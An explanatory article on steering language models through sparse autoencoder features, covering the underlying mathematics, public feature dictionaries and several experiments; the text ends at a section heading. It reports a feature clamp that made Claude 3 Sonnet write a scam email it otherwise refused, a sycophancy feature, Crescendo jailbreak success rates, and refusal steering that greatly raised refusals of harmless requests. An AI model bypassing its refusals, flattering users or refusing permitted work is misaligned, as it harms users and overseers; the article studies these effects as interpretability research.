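# Steering language model behaviour through sparse interpretable features and adapters

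## Background: sparse features, steering, adapters and preference training

A language model converts text into vectors of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Steering means changing some of the intermediate numbers while the model runs, without changing the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training.

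Steering through sparse interpretable features relies on a second, much smaller network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites the model's internal activity as a short list of active features from a dictionary of thousands. Many of these features respond to something a person can name, such as flattery or code syntax. In 2024 researchers turned such features up and down by hand. By 2025 some were training adapters, small modules attached to an otherwise frozen model, to choose which features to adjust and by how much at each token. They trained the adapters on the kind of preference data that developers use to tune chatbots. They hope that people can check an intervention built from nameable features more easily than one spread over billions of weights.

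### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep one running vector per token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It begins as the token's embedding, a vector from a lookup table. Attention layers move information into it from the streams of earlier tokens, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token separately. Both kinds of layer read the stream through a matrix and add their output to it, so at any depth the stream equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream's value for one token at one layer is called an activation, and steering edits these activations.

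Steering works because of this additive structure. A vector added at layer 12 stays available for every later layer to read unless some layer writes its negative. The stream also has no privileged basis, so rotating the whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The 300th coordinate of an activation therefore has no special meaning, and if the stream represents a concept, it does so as a direction.

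### More concepts than dimensions

The residual stream of Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, has 4,096 dimensions. If every concept needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, the model could represent at most 4,096 concepts, which seems too few for a system that can discuss most topics on the web.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how a network can store more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. They trained tiny networks to compress five features of differing importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored extra ones in directions that were no longer perpendicular. This causes interference, because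 one active feature now looks slightly like several others. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, filters out much of this interference, and a purely linear network did not learn to store the extra features. The researchers thought it very unclear how much would carry over from toy networks to real ones.

That doubt has grown. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that researchers, himself included, had misread the image-model circuit first used as evidence for superposition. He estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main function. A neuron here is one hidden unit of an MLP layer, and a pole is one sign of its activation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of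 sampled cases. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Contrary evidence comes from inneratom-ai (2026), who in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increases, but the number that must be kept rises about twentyfold, so a complete account in neurons gets longer.

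Feature steering needs directions with dependable effects, and an SAE supplies some, however this dispute is resolved. The dispute does weaken the older claim that interpreting a network requires first training an SAE. Each MLP neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, so a model's own neurons already form an alternative dictionary.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

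An SAE has two halves. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, write the standard version as:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x_hat = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder takes an activation x with d entries and produces a code f with many more, typically 16 times as many in the Qwen dictionaries. Each entry of f is the strength of one feature on this token. The decoder outputs x_hat, which is a constant plus a sum of a few feature directions, each weighted by its feature's strength. The direction of feature i, written d_i, is fixed and is a column of W_dec.

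Training minimises

L(x) = ‖x − x_hat‖² + α‖f‖₁

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second is the sum of all the strengths, weighted by a constant α. Without the second term the SAE could use every feature on every token and still score perfectly. With it, most entries of f end up at zero. Nobody supplies a list of concepts; the dictionary falls out of the pressure to rebuild activations from few parts.

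This penalty grows with the strength of the active features as well as their number, so it biases the strengths downward. Newer SAEs limit the number of active features without penalising their strength. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries and zeroes the rest. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, zeroes any entry below it and leaves larger entries unchanged. It is trained with a penalty on the number of active features (L0). McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) prefer JumpReLU in *Gemma Scope 2* but describe its advantage over the alternatives as slight.

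### A toy example

Let three concepts have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose an SAE has learned exactly these directions, uses them as the rows of W_enc and the columns of W_dec, and has zero biases.

If concept 1 is present alone at strength 2, then x = (2, 0). The three dot products are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU sets the negatives to zero, so f = (2, 0, 0), and decoding gives back exactly (2, 0). Two dimensions can represent three concepts in this way, provided only one is present at a time.

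If concept 2 is also present at strength 1, then x = 2d₁ + d₂ = (1.5, 0.87). The dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, and the code is (1.5, 0, 0). Concept 2 is missing from the code because d₁ points partly opposite to d₂, so concept 1 cancels concept 2 in the second dot product. The decoder returns x_hat = (1.5, 0), and concept 2 appears only in the error, e = x − x_hat = (0, 0.87).

A better encoder could output (2, 1, 0) and rebuild x perfectly, but training may not produce one. The incomplete code has a loss of 0.75 in squared error plus 1.5α, and the complete code has a loss of 3α. When α is above 0.5, the incomplete code has the lower loss, even though it omits a concept that is present.

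### Adding a direction and clamping a feature

The simplest edit adds a multiple of one feature's direction to the activation:

x′ = x + λd_i

A positive λ amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. In one example from *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), a Qwen3 model prompted in English switched to Chinese halfway through its answer. The team ranked the active features by strength, found one for Chinese text near the top, and suppressed it. The answer then stayed in English.

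Clamping sets the feature to a chosen strength c instead. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, spell out the steps: encode x, compute the error e = x − x_hat, overwrite f_i with c, decode the altered code, and add e back. Everything except feature i cancels, which leaves

x′ = x + (c − f_i)d_i

So clamping is also an addition, but its size depends on how active the feature already was. Setting c to zero removes the feature's contribution, which is one kind of ablation.

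The table shows both edits applied to the second toy activation. The last column shows the SAE's encoding of the edited activation.

| Edit | Activation afterwards | Strengths the SAE then reads |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5, 0, 0 |
| Add d₂ once | (1.0, 1.73) | 1.0, 1.0, 0 |
| Clamp feature 2 at 2, error added back | (0.5, 2.60) | 0.5, 2.0, 0 |
| Clamp feature 2 at 2, error dropped | (0.5, 1.73) | 0.5, 1.25, 0 |

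Every edit to feature 2 also lowered the reading of feature 1, which the experimenter had not edited. In a real model the directions are much closer to perpendicular, so each side effect is smaller, but there are thousands of them. In the third row, concept 2 was already present at strength 1, hidden in the error, so the activation now contains it at strength 3 although the experimenter intended 2.

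Adding the error back limits the edit to the chosen feature. Without it, even a clamp that leaves f_i at its existing value would replace x with x_hat on every token, and any damage from the poor reconstruction would look like an effect of the feature. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports sizeable errors for two public SAEs on layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The SAE with about 38 features active per token fails to reconstruct 23% of the variance in the activations, and the one with about 76 active misses 19%.

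The variance an SAE explains is also an imperfect guide to how well it preserves the model's predictions. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Qwen3-1.7B and measured the variance explained and the harm to the model's predictions when x_hat replaced x. Allowing more active features barely changed the variance explained but generally reduced the harm. Some of what the sparser code leaves out therefore accounts for little variance but still affects the model's predictions.

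### Where the labels come from

A trained dictionary is a list of numbered directions. To find the useful ones, a researcher can compare each feature's average strength on texts with some property to its average strength on texts without it, and take the features with the largest gap. This method needs no feature labels, but the researcher must choose the property in advance. Alternatively, the researcher can label the whole dictionary, but with thousands or millions of features, language models have to write the labels.

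Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open version of this process:

1. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model and recorded where each feature was active.
2. For each feature they showed 40 short excerpts, with the activating tokens marked, to Llama 3.1 70B, which wrote a label.
3. They gave the label to a scoring model and tested whether it could tell texts that activate the feature from texts that do not.

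Labelling a million features at their settings cost about $200. Labels written only from excerpts with the strongest activations tend to be clear but too narrow, while excerpts spread evenly over all activation strengths can produce labels too broad to be informative.

Most of the labels people use come from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, where GPT-4o-mini writes them by default. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how these labels can fail. Neuronpedia's label for one feature of Gemma 2 9B described coding syntax and web development, but a text written to fit that label did not activate the feature. The paper's own label named the Dart programming language and its core library, and a text written to fit it produced an activation of 135.5.

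All of this describes what activates a feature, which may not match how the feature affects the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation, but there is no simple description of the text that activates it. A label can also be accurate at one steering strength and wrong at another. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports this for a feature labelled as an AI's disclaimers about itself.

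### Public dictionaries in 2026

Training SAEs for every layer of a model is expensive, so most steering work borrows from a few open releases.

| Release | Models covered | Features per dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (July 2024) | Gemma 2, chiefly 2B and 9B | 16k and 131k, among others |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | 32k, among others |
| Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) | Gemma 3, all five sizes from 270M to 27B | 16k to 1 million |
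| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | 32k to 128k |

Google DeepMind (2024) released the first Gemma Scope as a collection of hundreds of SAEs. The second release was far larger, with over a trillion trained parameters in total, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). Each SAE is specific to one site in one model, so feature 6159 at layer 20 has no connection with feature 6159 at layer 21.

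The version of the model used to train the SAE can also matter. Six of the seven Qwen-Scope models are base models, which have had no chat training, but people usually want to steer chat models. McDougall and colleagues addressed this by further training their base-model SAEs on responses from the chat versions of Gemma 3. Where no chat-adapted SAE exists, researchers often apply the base-model SAE to the chat model and accept the mismatch.

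### Preference pairs and the losses that use them

Each example in preference training consists of a prompt x, a better response y_w and a worse response y_l. A common source is UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with several model-written responses to each. GPT-4 rated the responses in the original release, while Ferrao and colleagues use a version scored by a reward model, a network trained to grade responses. The "human preferences" in this literature are therefore often a model's estimate of what people would like.

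Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer. It then trains the language model by reinforcement learning to write responses that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither the separate reward model nor the reinforcement learning. Its loss for one pair is

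L_DPO = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, π_ref is the same quantity for a frozen reference model, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) maps any number to between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are normally identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the better response and halves that of the worse one, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.63. The loss depends only on how the model's probabilities differ from the reference model's, and β sets how strongly the loss ties the model to the reference.

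SimPO (simple preference optimisation) drops the reference model:

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ )

Here |y| is the length of a response in tokens, so the loss compares average log-probabilities per token and doesn't penalize a response merely for being long. The constant γ is the margin by which the better response's score, β times its average, should exceed the worse one's. With β = 10, γ = 5 and per-token averages of −1.0 for the better response and −1.2 for the worse, the model already ranks the pair correctly, but the loss is still about 3.05 because the scores differ by only 2. SimPO loss values therefore cannot be compared with DPO loss values. SimPO uses less memory because it doesn't need a second model, but nothing in its formula keeps the trained model close to its starting point, which matters when checking whether training has damaged the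 model.

### LoRA and other adapters

Either loss can train all of a model's weights or only a small addition to them. The usual small addition is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices B and A whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W has about 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so together they have 65,536 trainable numbers, 0.4% as many as W. After training, one can add BA to W, so the model runs as fast as before.

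LoRA is the natural comparison for feature adapters such as FSRL. Both leave the original weights frozen, but feature adapters make their changes by adjusting the strength of SAE features.

### The benchmarks

Five tests recur in this literature:

- MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school to professional level.
- TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids repeating common misconceptions.
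- GSM8K tests multi-step arithmetic with grade-school word problems.
- AlpacaEval tests how often a judge model picks the answers over a reference model's answers to the same instructions.
- MT-Bench tests two-turn conversations, which a judge model grades.

Researchers mostly use MMLU and GSM8K to check for damage to a model's existing abilities. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench measure something closer to what preference training aims to improve, but their scores come from a judge model and can reflect length or formatting as well as substance.

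### Four questions for an audit

To audit an intervention is to answer four questions about it.

1. **What was changed?** For a feature edit the answer is a list: these features, by these amounts, on this token. The length of the list is the L0 of the edit, and a list of five is a different proposition from a list of ninety.
2. **What does the change mean?** Here the auditor leans on labels, with all the weaknesses that labels have.
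3. **What does it cause?** Labels cannot settle this. The auditor has to run the model with part of the edit set to zero and see which behaviour goes away.
4. **Does the account cover the whole change?** The listed features may explain only part of the effect. Others may lack a usable label, or the edit may act through something that the dictionary never captured, as with concept 2 in the toy example.

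Feature steering answers the first question by construction. It makes the other three easier to pose, and experiments still have to answer them.

Retrained weights are harder to inspect. Subtracting the old weights from the new shows exactly what changed, but the result is millions or billions of unlabelled numbers. The effect of a change ΔW on a token is ΔW times that token's activation, so it varies with the input, and every later layer transforms it further. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so a matrix entry that writes to its 300th coordinate, for example, has no predefined meaning. Ferrao and colleagues add that preference training stores the new behaviour in the same parameters as the model's older abilities, which makes the two hard to separate.

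Weights can still be audited. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model, and found that the comparison helps an auditor uncover hidden behaviours introduced by fine-tuning. They needed a vocabulary to describe the neurons and experiments to test what the neurons did, and an auditor of feature edits needs the same things.

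## Features set by hand: the Golden Gate Bridge, social bias and refusal

In the 2024 experiments, researchers searched a dictionary for a promising feature, chose a strength, and applied the same edit on every token. The effects were hard to predict. The edits changed behaviour that the features' labels didn't indicate, and past a certain strength they made the model worse at unrelated tasks.

### Finding features in Claude 3 Sonnet

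In May 2024, researchers at Anthropic applied SAEs to its model Claude 3 Sonnet, which was already in public use. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

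Nobody can read through millions of features, so the team searched with prompts. They ran a short text about a concept through the model, ranked the features active on a chosen token by activation strength, and read their automatically generated labels. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top feature was for that bridge. It was followed by features for the word "bridge" in several languages, for phrases containing "Golden Gate", and for landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Features for punctuation and syntax often ranked near the top too. To remove them, the team used several prompts and kept only features that were active on all of them and inactive on a few contrasting prompts.

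The researchers then checked what activated each feature by having Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate about 1,000 activations of each from 0 to 3 for how well the text matched the proposed meaning. Strong activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature came almost entirely from mentions of the bridge, while weaker ones also came from mentions of other bridges and tourist sites. The feature also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on text.

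To find out what a feature does, the team clamped it at every token position, including those in the user's prompt. They measured the clamping strength in multiples of the feature's largest activation in the SAE's training data.

| Feature | Clamped at | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | Identified itself as the bridge |
| Errors in code | 3 | Reported an error in correct code |
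| Errors in code | −5 | Gave the output that faulty code would have had without its bug |
| Functions that add | 5 | Answered that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3 |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Called a user who claimed to have coined "Stop and smell the roses" an unmatched genius |
| Scam emails | 10 | Wrote a scam email that it otherwise refused to write |
| AI assistant | −2 | Described itself as a person |

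The code-error feature is the most convincing of these. It responded to a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero. Clamping it up and down had opposite effects, both consistent with a feature that represents code errors.

Templeton and colleagues usually had to set a feature above its highest observed strength to get an interesting effect. They suspected that this was because related features normally activate together, so raising only one requires an unusually high strength. They mostly used values between −10 and 10 times the observed maximum. At 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as a single repeated token.

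The table shows individual transcripts, and the paper gives no success rates for them. The paper also makes a small comparison with a simpler method, using seven cases in which feature steering had already worked. For each case, the team built an ordinary steering vector by subtracting the activations on one or two contrasting examples from those on one or two positive ones. The vector worked about as well as the feature in two cases and failed in five. The comparison favours features because the team chose cases where features had succeeded and gave the vectors very little data. Templeton and colleagues thought that vectors built from more examples might match or beat features, which the AxBench benchmark later tested at scale.

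The team also compared ways to choose features. They gave the model a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then removed features one at a time to see which supported the answer, Sacramento. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal mattered most. Across this prompt and one other, a feature's activation had a correlation of just 0.12 with the effect of removing it. The correlation was 0.81 for attribution, which uses gradients to estimate each feature's effect on the output and takes little compute. Ranking features by activation can therefore easily miss the ones that drive the behaviour.

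### The public demonstration

For 24 hours in the same month, the public could talk to a version of Sonnet with the bridge feature turned up. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, gives some typical replies. Asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison (2024) describes asking the model for pet pelican names. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

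The demonstration let outsiders try the edit on questions that Anthropic had not selected, and the effect still appeared. Because the edit was static, the clamp was equally strong whatever the topic, and most replies mentioned the bridge whether or not it was relevant. Anthropic called the edit "precise, surgical", which is a fair description of the change to the activations but not of the change in behaviour. The demonstration did not measure whether the model had become worse at other tasks.

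### An Eiffel Tower feature in Llama

A later reproduction with openly available tools provides some of the missing measurements. The experimenter searched Neuronpedia for Eiffel Tower features in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a 32-layer model from Meta, and found one clear candidate in layer 15. Its highest recorded activation was 4.77.

Choosing the strength was the hard part. When the experimenter asked the model who it was, adding the feature's direction at strength 8 made it claim to be a large metal structure, and strength 11 produced repetitive gibberish. When the experimenter asked for business ideas, strength 8 had no obvious effect and strength 11 made the model clearly mention the tower, so no single setting suited both prompts.

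To search more systematically, the experimenter followed AxBench in having a language model grade each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three scales: whether it mentioned the tower, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The harmonic mean combines the three grades:

score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

An answer that scores zero on any scale scores zero overall, so a fluent answer that doesn't mention the tower scores zero, as does gibberish about it. In a sweep over strengths using 50 instructions from AlpacaEval, the best setting was about half the typical length of an activation vector at that layer, or roughly twice the feature's recorded maximum. Many of the Sonnet examples used 5 to 10 times the maximum. In Llama that would have meant strengths of about 25 to 50, and almost everything above 20 gave gibberish. It is unclear why Sonnet stayed coherent at much higher multiples.

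On a larger set of 400 instructions, the steered model averaged 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. Its combined score was 0.44, compared with 1.67 for the unsteered model with a system prompt telling it to refer to the tower in every response. If every answer had earned the three average grades, the steered model's combined score would have been about 1.0. The much lower actual score means that many answers failed completely on at least one scale while others did reasonably well.

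Clamping the feature produced more mentions of the tower than adding a fixed amount, without harming fluency. This may be because later parts of the model partly cancel the added direction, and clamping makes up for it. AxBench, however, had found the reverse on Gemma models. A lower sampling temperature and a penalty on repeated tokens made the text more fluent, though both affect only the choice of words and not the edited activations.

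The experimenter also tried steering several features at once. Templeton and colleagues suspected that a single feature needs extreme force because related features stay inactive. If so, raising the related features too should help, and this experiment was a rough test of that. A search found 19 Eiffel Tower features across seven layers. The experimenter took eight from layers 11 to 23 and tuned their strengths with Bayesian optimisation, a method for searching many settings when each trial takes a lot of compute and gives a noisy result. Steering two or all eight barely improved on steering one. Fluency and instruction-following rose a little, and mentions of the tower fell slightly. The extra features may have been duplicates, or the search may have missed a better combination because the score was so noisy. The prompt still did much better, at least for this one concept in this one model.

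### Twenty-nine features and social bias

Reducing social bias is more useful to developers than making a model mention a landmark. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) describes the first broad set of measurements of steering for this purpose. The team took 29 features from the 34-million-feature Sonnet dictionary. Most concerned stereotypes, discrimination, political views or neutrality, and a few were less closely related to bias, such as one for Asian food.

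They steered each feature at nine strengths from −20 to 20 and measured three things:

- **General ability**, with MMLU and with PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research.
- **Social bias**, with BBQ, a multiple-choice test that covers nine kinds of bias, including age, gender identity, disability and religion.
- **Political leaning**, with multiple-choice questions on abortion and immigration.

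The model answered every question ten times, and the team estimated its accuracy from those samples, which left some noise in the results.

General ability held up at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply beyond that range. The range was the same for all 29 features, which surprised the team. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) includes transcripts in which the model completed a sentence about asking a nurse a question while a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" was steered. At strength 5, the model used "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a female profession. At 12, it abandoned the sentence and rambled about men in elementary teaching.

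Within the safe range, steering had large effects, including some on topics outside the feature's label. The table shows the changes as steering strength rose from −5 to 5.

| Feature turned up | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score | up 10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias score | up 13% |
| Pro-life, anti-abortion | Anti-abortion answers | up 50 points |
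| Pro-life, anti-abortion | Anti-immigration answers | up 21.6 points |
| Immigrants taking jobs | Anti-immigration answers | changed by 3.9 points |
| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | down 47 points |
| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-immigration answers | from 25% to almost zero |

In the first row, turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias raised the bias score, although its label would lead one to expect a reduction. The nurse transcript suggests why. The feature is active in discussions of gender bias, and raising it made the model bring gender stereotypes into its answer, along with the stereotyped pronoun. The label correctly described the feature's topic but not the direction in which it would push the answers, so steering by label alone can have the opposite of the intended effect.

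The pro-life feature changed the model's answers about immigration more than five times as much as the immigration feature did. Prompts had a similar side effect, so this may not mean that the feature failed to isolate one concept. When Durmus told the model in a prompt that it generally supported abortion rights, it chose anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time, compared with 51.45% when it was told that it generally opposed abortion. The model has probably learned from its training text that the two opinions tend to go together, in which case even a feature that represented only one of them would shift the other. This explanation fits the political results better than it fits the rise in age bias.

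Turning up either the "neutrality and impartiality" feature or the "multiple perspectives and balance" feature tended to lower bias on all nine BBQ categories. At strength 5, the multiple perspectives feature lowered the overall bias score by about 3%, age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, with no loss of accuracy on the test. The neutrality feature slightly reduced accuracy, possibly because it nudged the model towards noncommittal answers. These are correct for BBQ questions where the text gives too little information, but wrong where the text settles the answer, so giving more of them could lower the bias score while reducing accuracy.

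Anthropic's team did not compare these features with ordinary steering vectors. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues later computed one such vector for each of eight kinds of bias, using BBQ's own questions. When tuned on BBQ, the vectors improved scores there by 12.8% on average and did better than prompting. The gain shrank to 1% on StereoSet, another bias test, so much of it may have been specific to BBQ. The two experiments used different models and measures, and do not show whether the SAE gave Anthropic's team any advantage.

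Anthropic concluded that feature steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes. The tests covered 29 features out of millions. They used only multiple-choice questions, so they could easily have missed damage to longer answers. The steering applied to the question as well as the answer, so it may have altered how the model read the text it was supposed to judge.

### Strengthening refusal in Phi-3 Mini

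Refusing harmful requests is a harder test, because a useful edit has to make the model refuse more dangerous requests without refusing more innocent ones. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to steer refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that already had extensive safety training. They trained a TopK SAE on the model's sixth layer. The SAE had 24,576 features, of which 32 were active on each token.

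They found their feature in two steps. First they asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and recorded the fewer than 100 features that were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They then clamped these candidates at a strength of 12 and counted refusals on a sample of 250 prompts. Several features increased refusals, and feature 22373 did so most consistently. This procedure tests what a feature does without using its label, so it avoids the problem in the bias study.

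The team then compared two clamp strengths with the unmodified model and with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering. Their tests included Wild Guard, XSTest and Crescendo. Wild Guard contains harmful and harmless requests, many of them elaborately disguised. XSTest has short requests, including innocent questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. Crescendo is an attack that works up to a harmful request over several turns. All figures are percentages.

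| Measure | Unmodified | System prompt | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, Wild Guard | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Harmless requests refused, Wild Guard | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| Harmful requests refused, XSTest | 90.5 | 96.5 | 92.0 | 94.0 |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 21.6 | 55.2 | 36.4 | 45.6 |
| Crescendo attacks that succeeded | 55.9 | 29.4 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
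| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0 | 67.2 | 60.1 | 53.8 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

On Wild Guard, clamping the feature at 10 raised the refusal rate by 32 points for harmful requests and 35 points for harmless ones. The gap between the two rates was 52 points before steering and 50 after, and it shrank to 28 at a clamp of 12. So the feature mostly made the model refuse more requests of both kinds, without making it better at telling them apart. The system prompt had the same weakness, and on XSTest it caused more needless refusals than either clamp did.

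The two methods differed most in their effect on unrelated abilities. The system prompt left MMLU and GSM8K scores roughly unchanged. Clamping at 10 lowered scores by roughly 10 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K. Clamping at 12 more than halved the GSM8K score and left MMLU not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's benchmark answers, and they had kept the SAE's error term, so neither refusals nor poor reconstruction explained the lower scores. Scores fell in every MMLU category, including mathematics, and the steered model developed a strong preference for answer C. To see whether refusal was a special case, they steered a feature for western philosophy, which lowered benchmark scores even more in some settings. With that feature turned up, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. A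 first check on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct showed the same pattern in a milder form. Refusals of harmful Wild Guard requests rose from 59.8% to 80.0%, refusals of harmless ones rose from 3.1% to 11.9%, and MMLU fell from 68.0% to 59.1%.

These losses seem to contradict the safe range in the bias study. The steering strengths can't be compared, because the Phi-3 clamps are raw values and those in the Sonnet paper are multiples of each feature's maximum. But O'Brien and colleagues observed that Phi-3's text mostly began to change only above a clamp of about 10, and by then MMLU had already dropped. Phi-3 therefore had hardly any of the room that Sonnet had to steer before the damage set in. Sonnet's dictionary was more than a thousand times larger and came from the middle of the model instead of an early layer. Any of these differences could matter, and no one has varied them one at a time. Scores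 on tests like MMLU and GSM8K are therefore as important as the target behaviour for any later method that edits features, including the trained adapter FSRL.

O'Brien and colleagues suggested steering only when a separate classifier flags the request, so that the model would stay unmodified for harmless prompts. Of two papers from 2026, one instead tries to choose features with fewer side effects in advance, and the other applies the edit less often.

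### Predicting side effects before steering

O'Brien and colleagues tested each candidate feature by steering it, which takes a separate set of runs for every feature. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, asked whether easily computed statistics can identify, before any steering, which features will cause side effects.

Duan used two measures of how cleanly a feature steers. Stability measures whether the edit pushes the output the same way in different contexts. Steering changes the model's logits, the raw scores for every possible next token, and stability is the average cosine similarity between the change in each context and the mean change over all contexts. It is 1 when the changes all have the same direction and near 0 when their directions are unrelated. Collateral measures how much the edit affects other features. It is the number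 of features at a later layer whose strength shifts by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the logits.

A simple approximation suggests why these quantities might be predictable. If u_j is the strength of feature j at the later layer and h is the activation before the edit, then a small step α along the steered feature's direction d changes u_j by about

Δu_j ≈ α ∇u_j(h) · d

The gradient ∇u_j(h) is the direction in which u_j rises fastest. Steering a feature whose direction lies close to many others will probably disturb more features, because its direction overlaps with more of these gradients. The toy example in the previous section showed this on a small scale.

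Duan measured both quantities for 300 features in each of four models, using passages from Wikipedia, then used a regression to predict how cleanly held-out features would steer. The predictors included how crowded a feature's neighbourhood is, how often it is active alongside other features, and how strongly its direction directly affects the logits. To test whether the predictions help in choosing features, Duan ranked new features by predicted cleanliness and steered with the top and bottom groups on fresh text.

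| Model | Correlation with measured stability | Correlation with measured collateral | Features ranked as clean, on fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | More stable, less collateral |
| Pythia 70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | More stable |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | Slightly less collateral |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | Less collateral |

The predictions beat those based only on a feature's frequency or typical strength in all four models, though by less in Gemma. The practical gain was moderate. In Llama, features ranked as clean caused about a quarter less collateral for the same effect than those ranked as messy (0.209 against 0.281). Stability was nearly the same, at 0.22 for clean features and 0.21 for messy ones. Both values are low, so even a "clean" Llama feature pushed the output in quite different directions across contexts. The corresponding stability in Pythia,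 a far smaller model, was 0.88.

Crowding was the best predictor in GPT-2, but in Llama the best predictor of collateral was the feature's direct effect on the logits. When Duan replaced Llama's 32,000-feature dictionary with one of 128,000, the predictions remained useful but became less reliable for selecting features. Anyone using the method must therefore first steer a sample of features in their own model and fit the regression to the results.

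The larger doubt is that the steering was so weak. Duan added each feature's direction once, at strength 1, on the last token only. In Llama this changed the logits by a vector of length about 12.8 across a vocabulary of some 128,000 tokens, or around 0.04 per token. Clamps that change what a model talks about are far stronger, and the approximation above holds only for small steps. In GPT-2, the advantage in collateral had already weakened when Duan doubled the strength. The experiments also measure only internal features and logits, so they do not show whether this screening would have helped O'Brien and colleagues find a refusal feature they could steer without lowering MMLU scores.

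### Steering a random fraction of tokens

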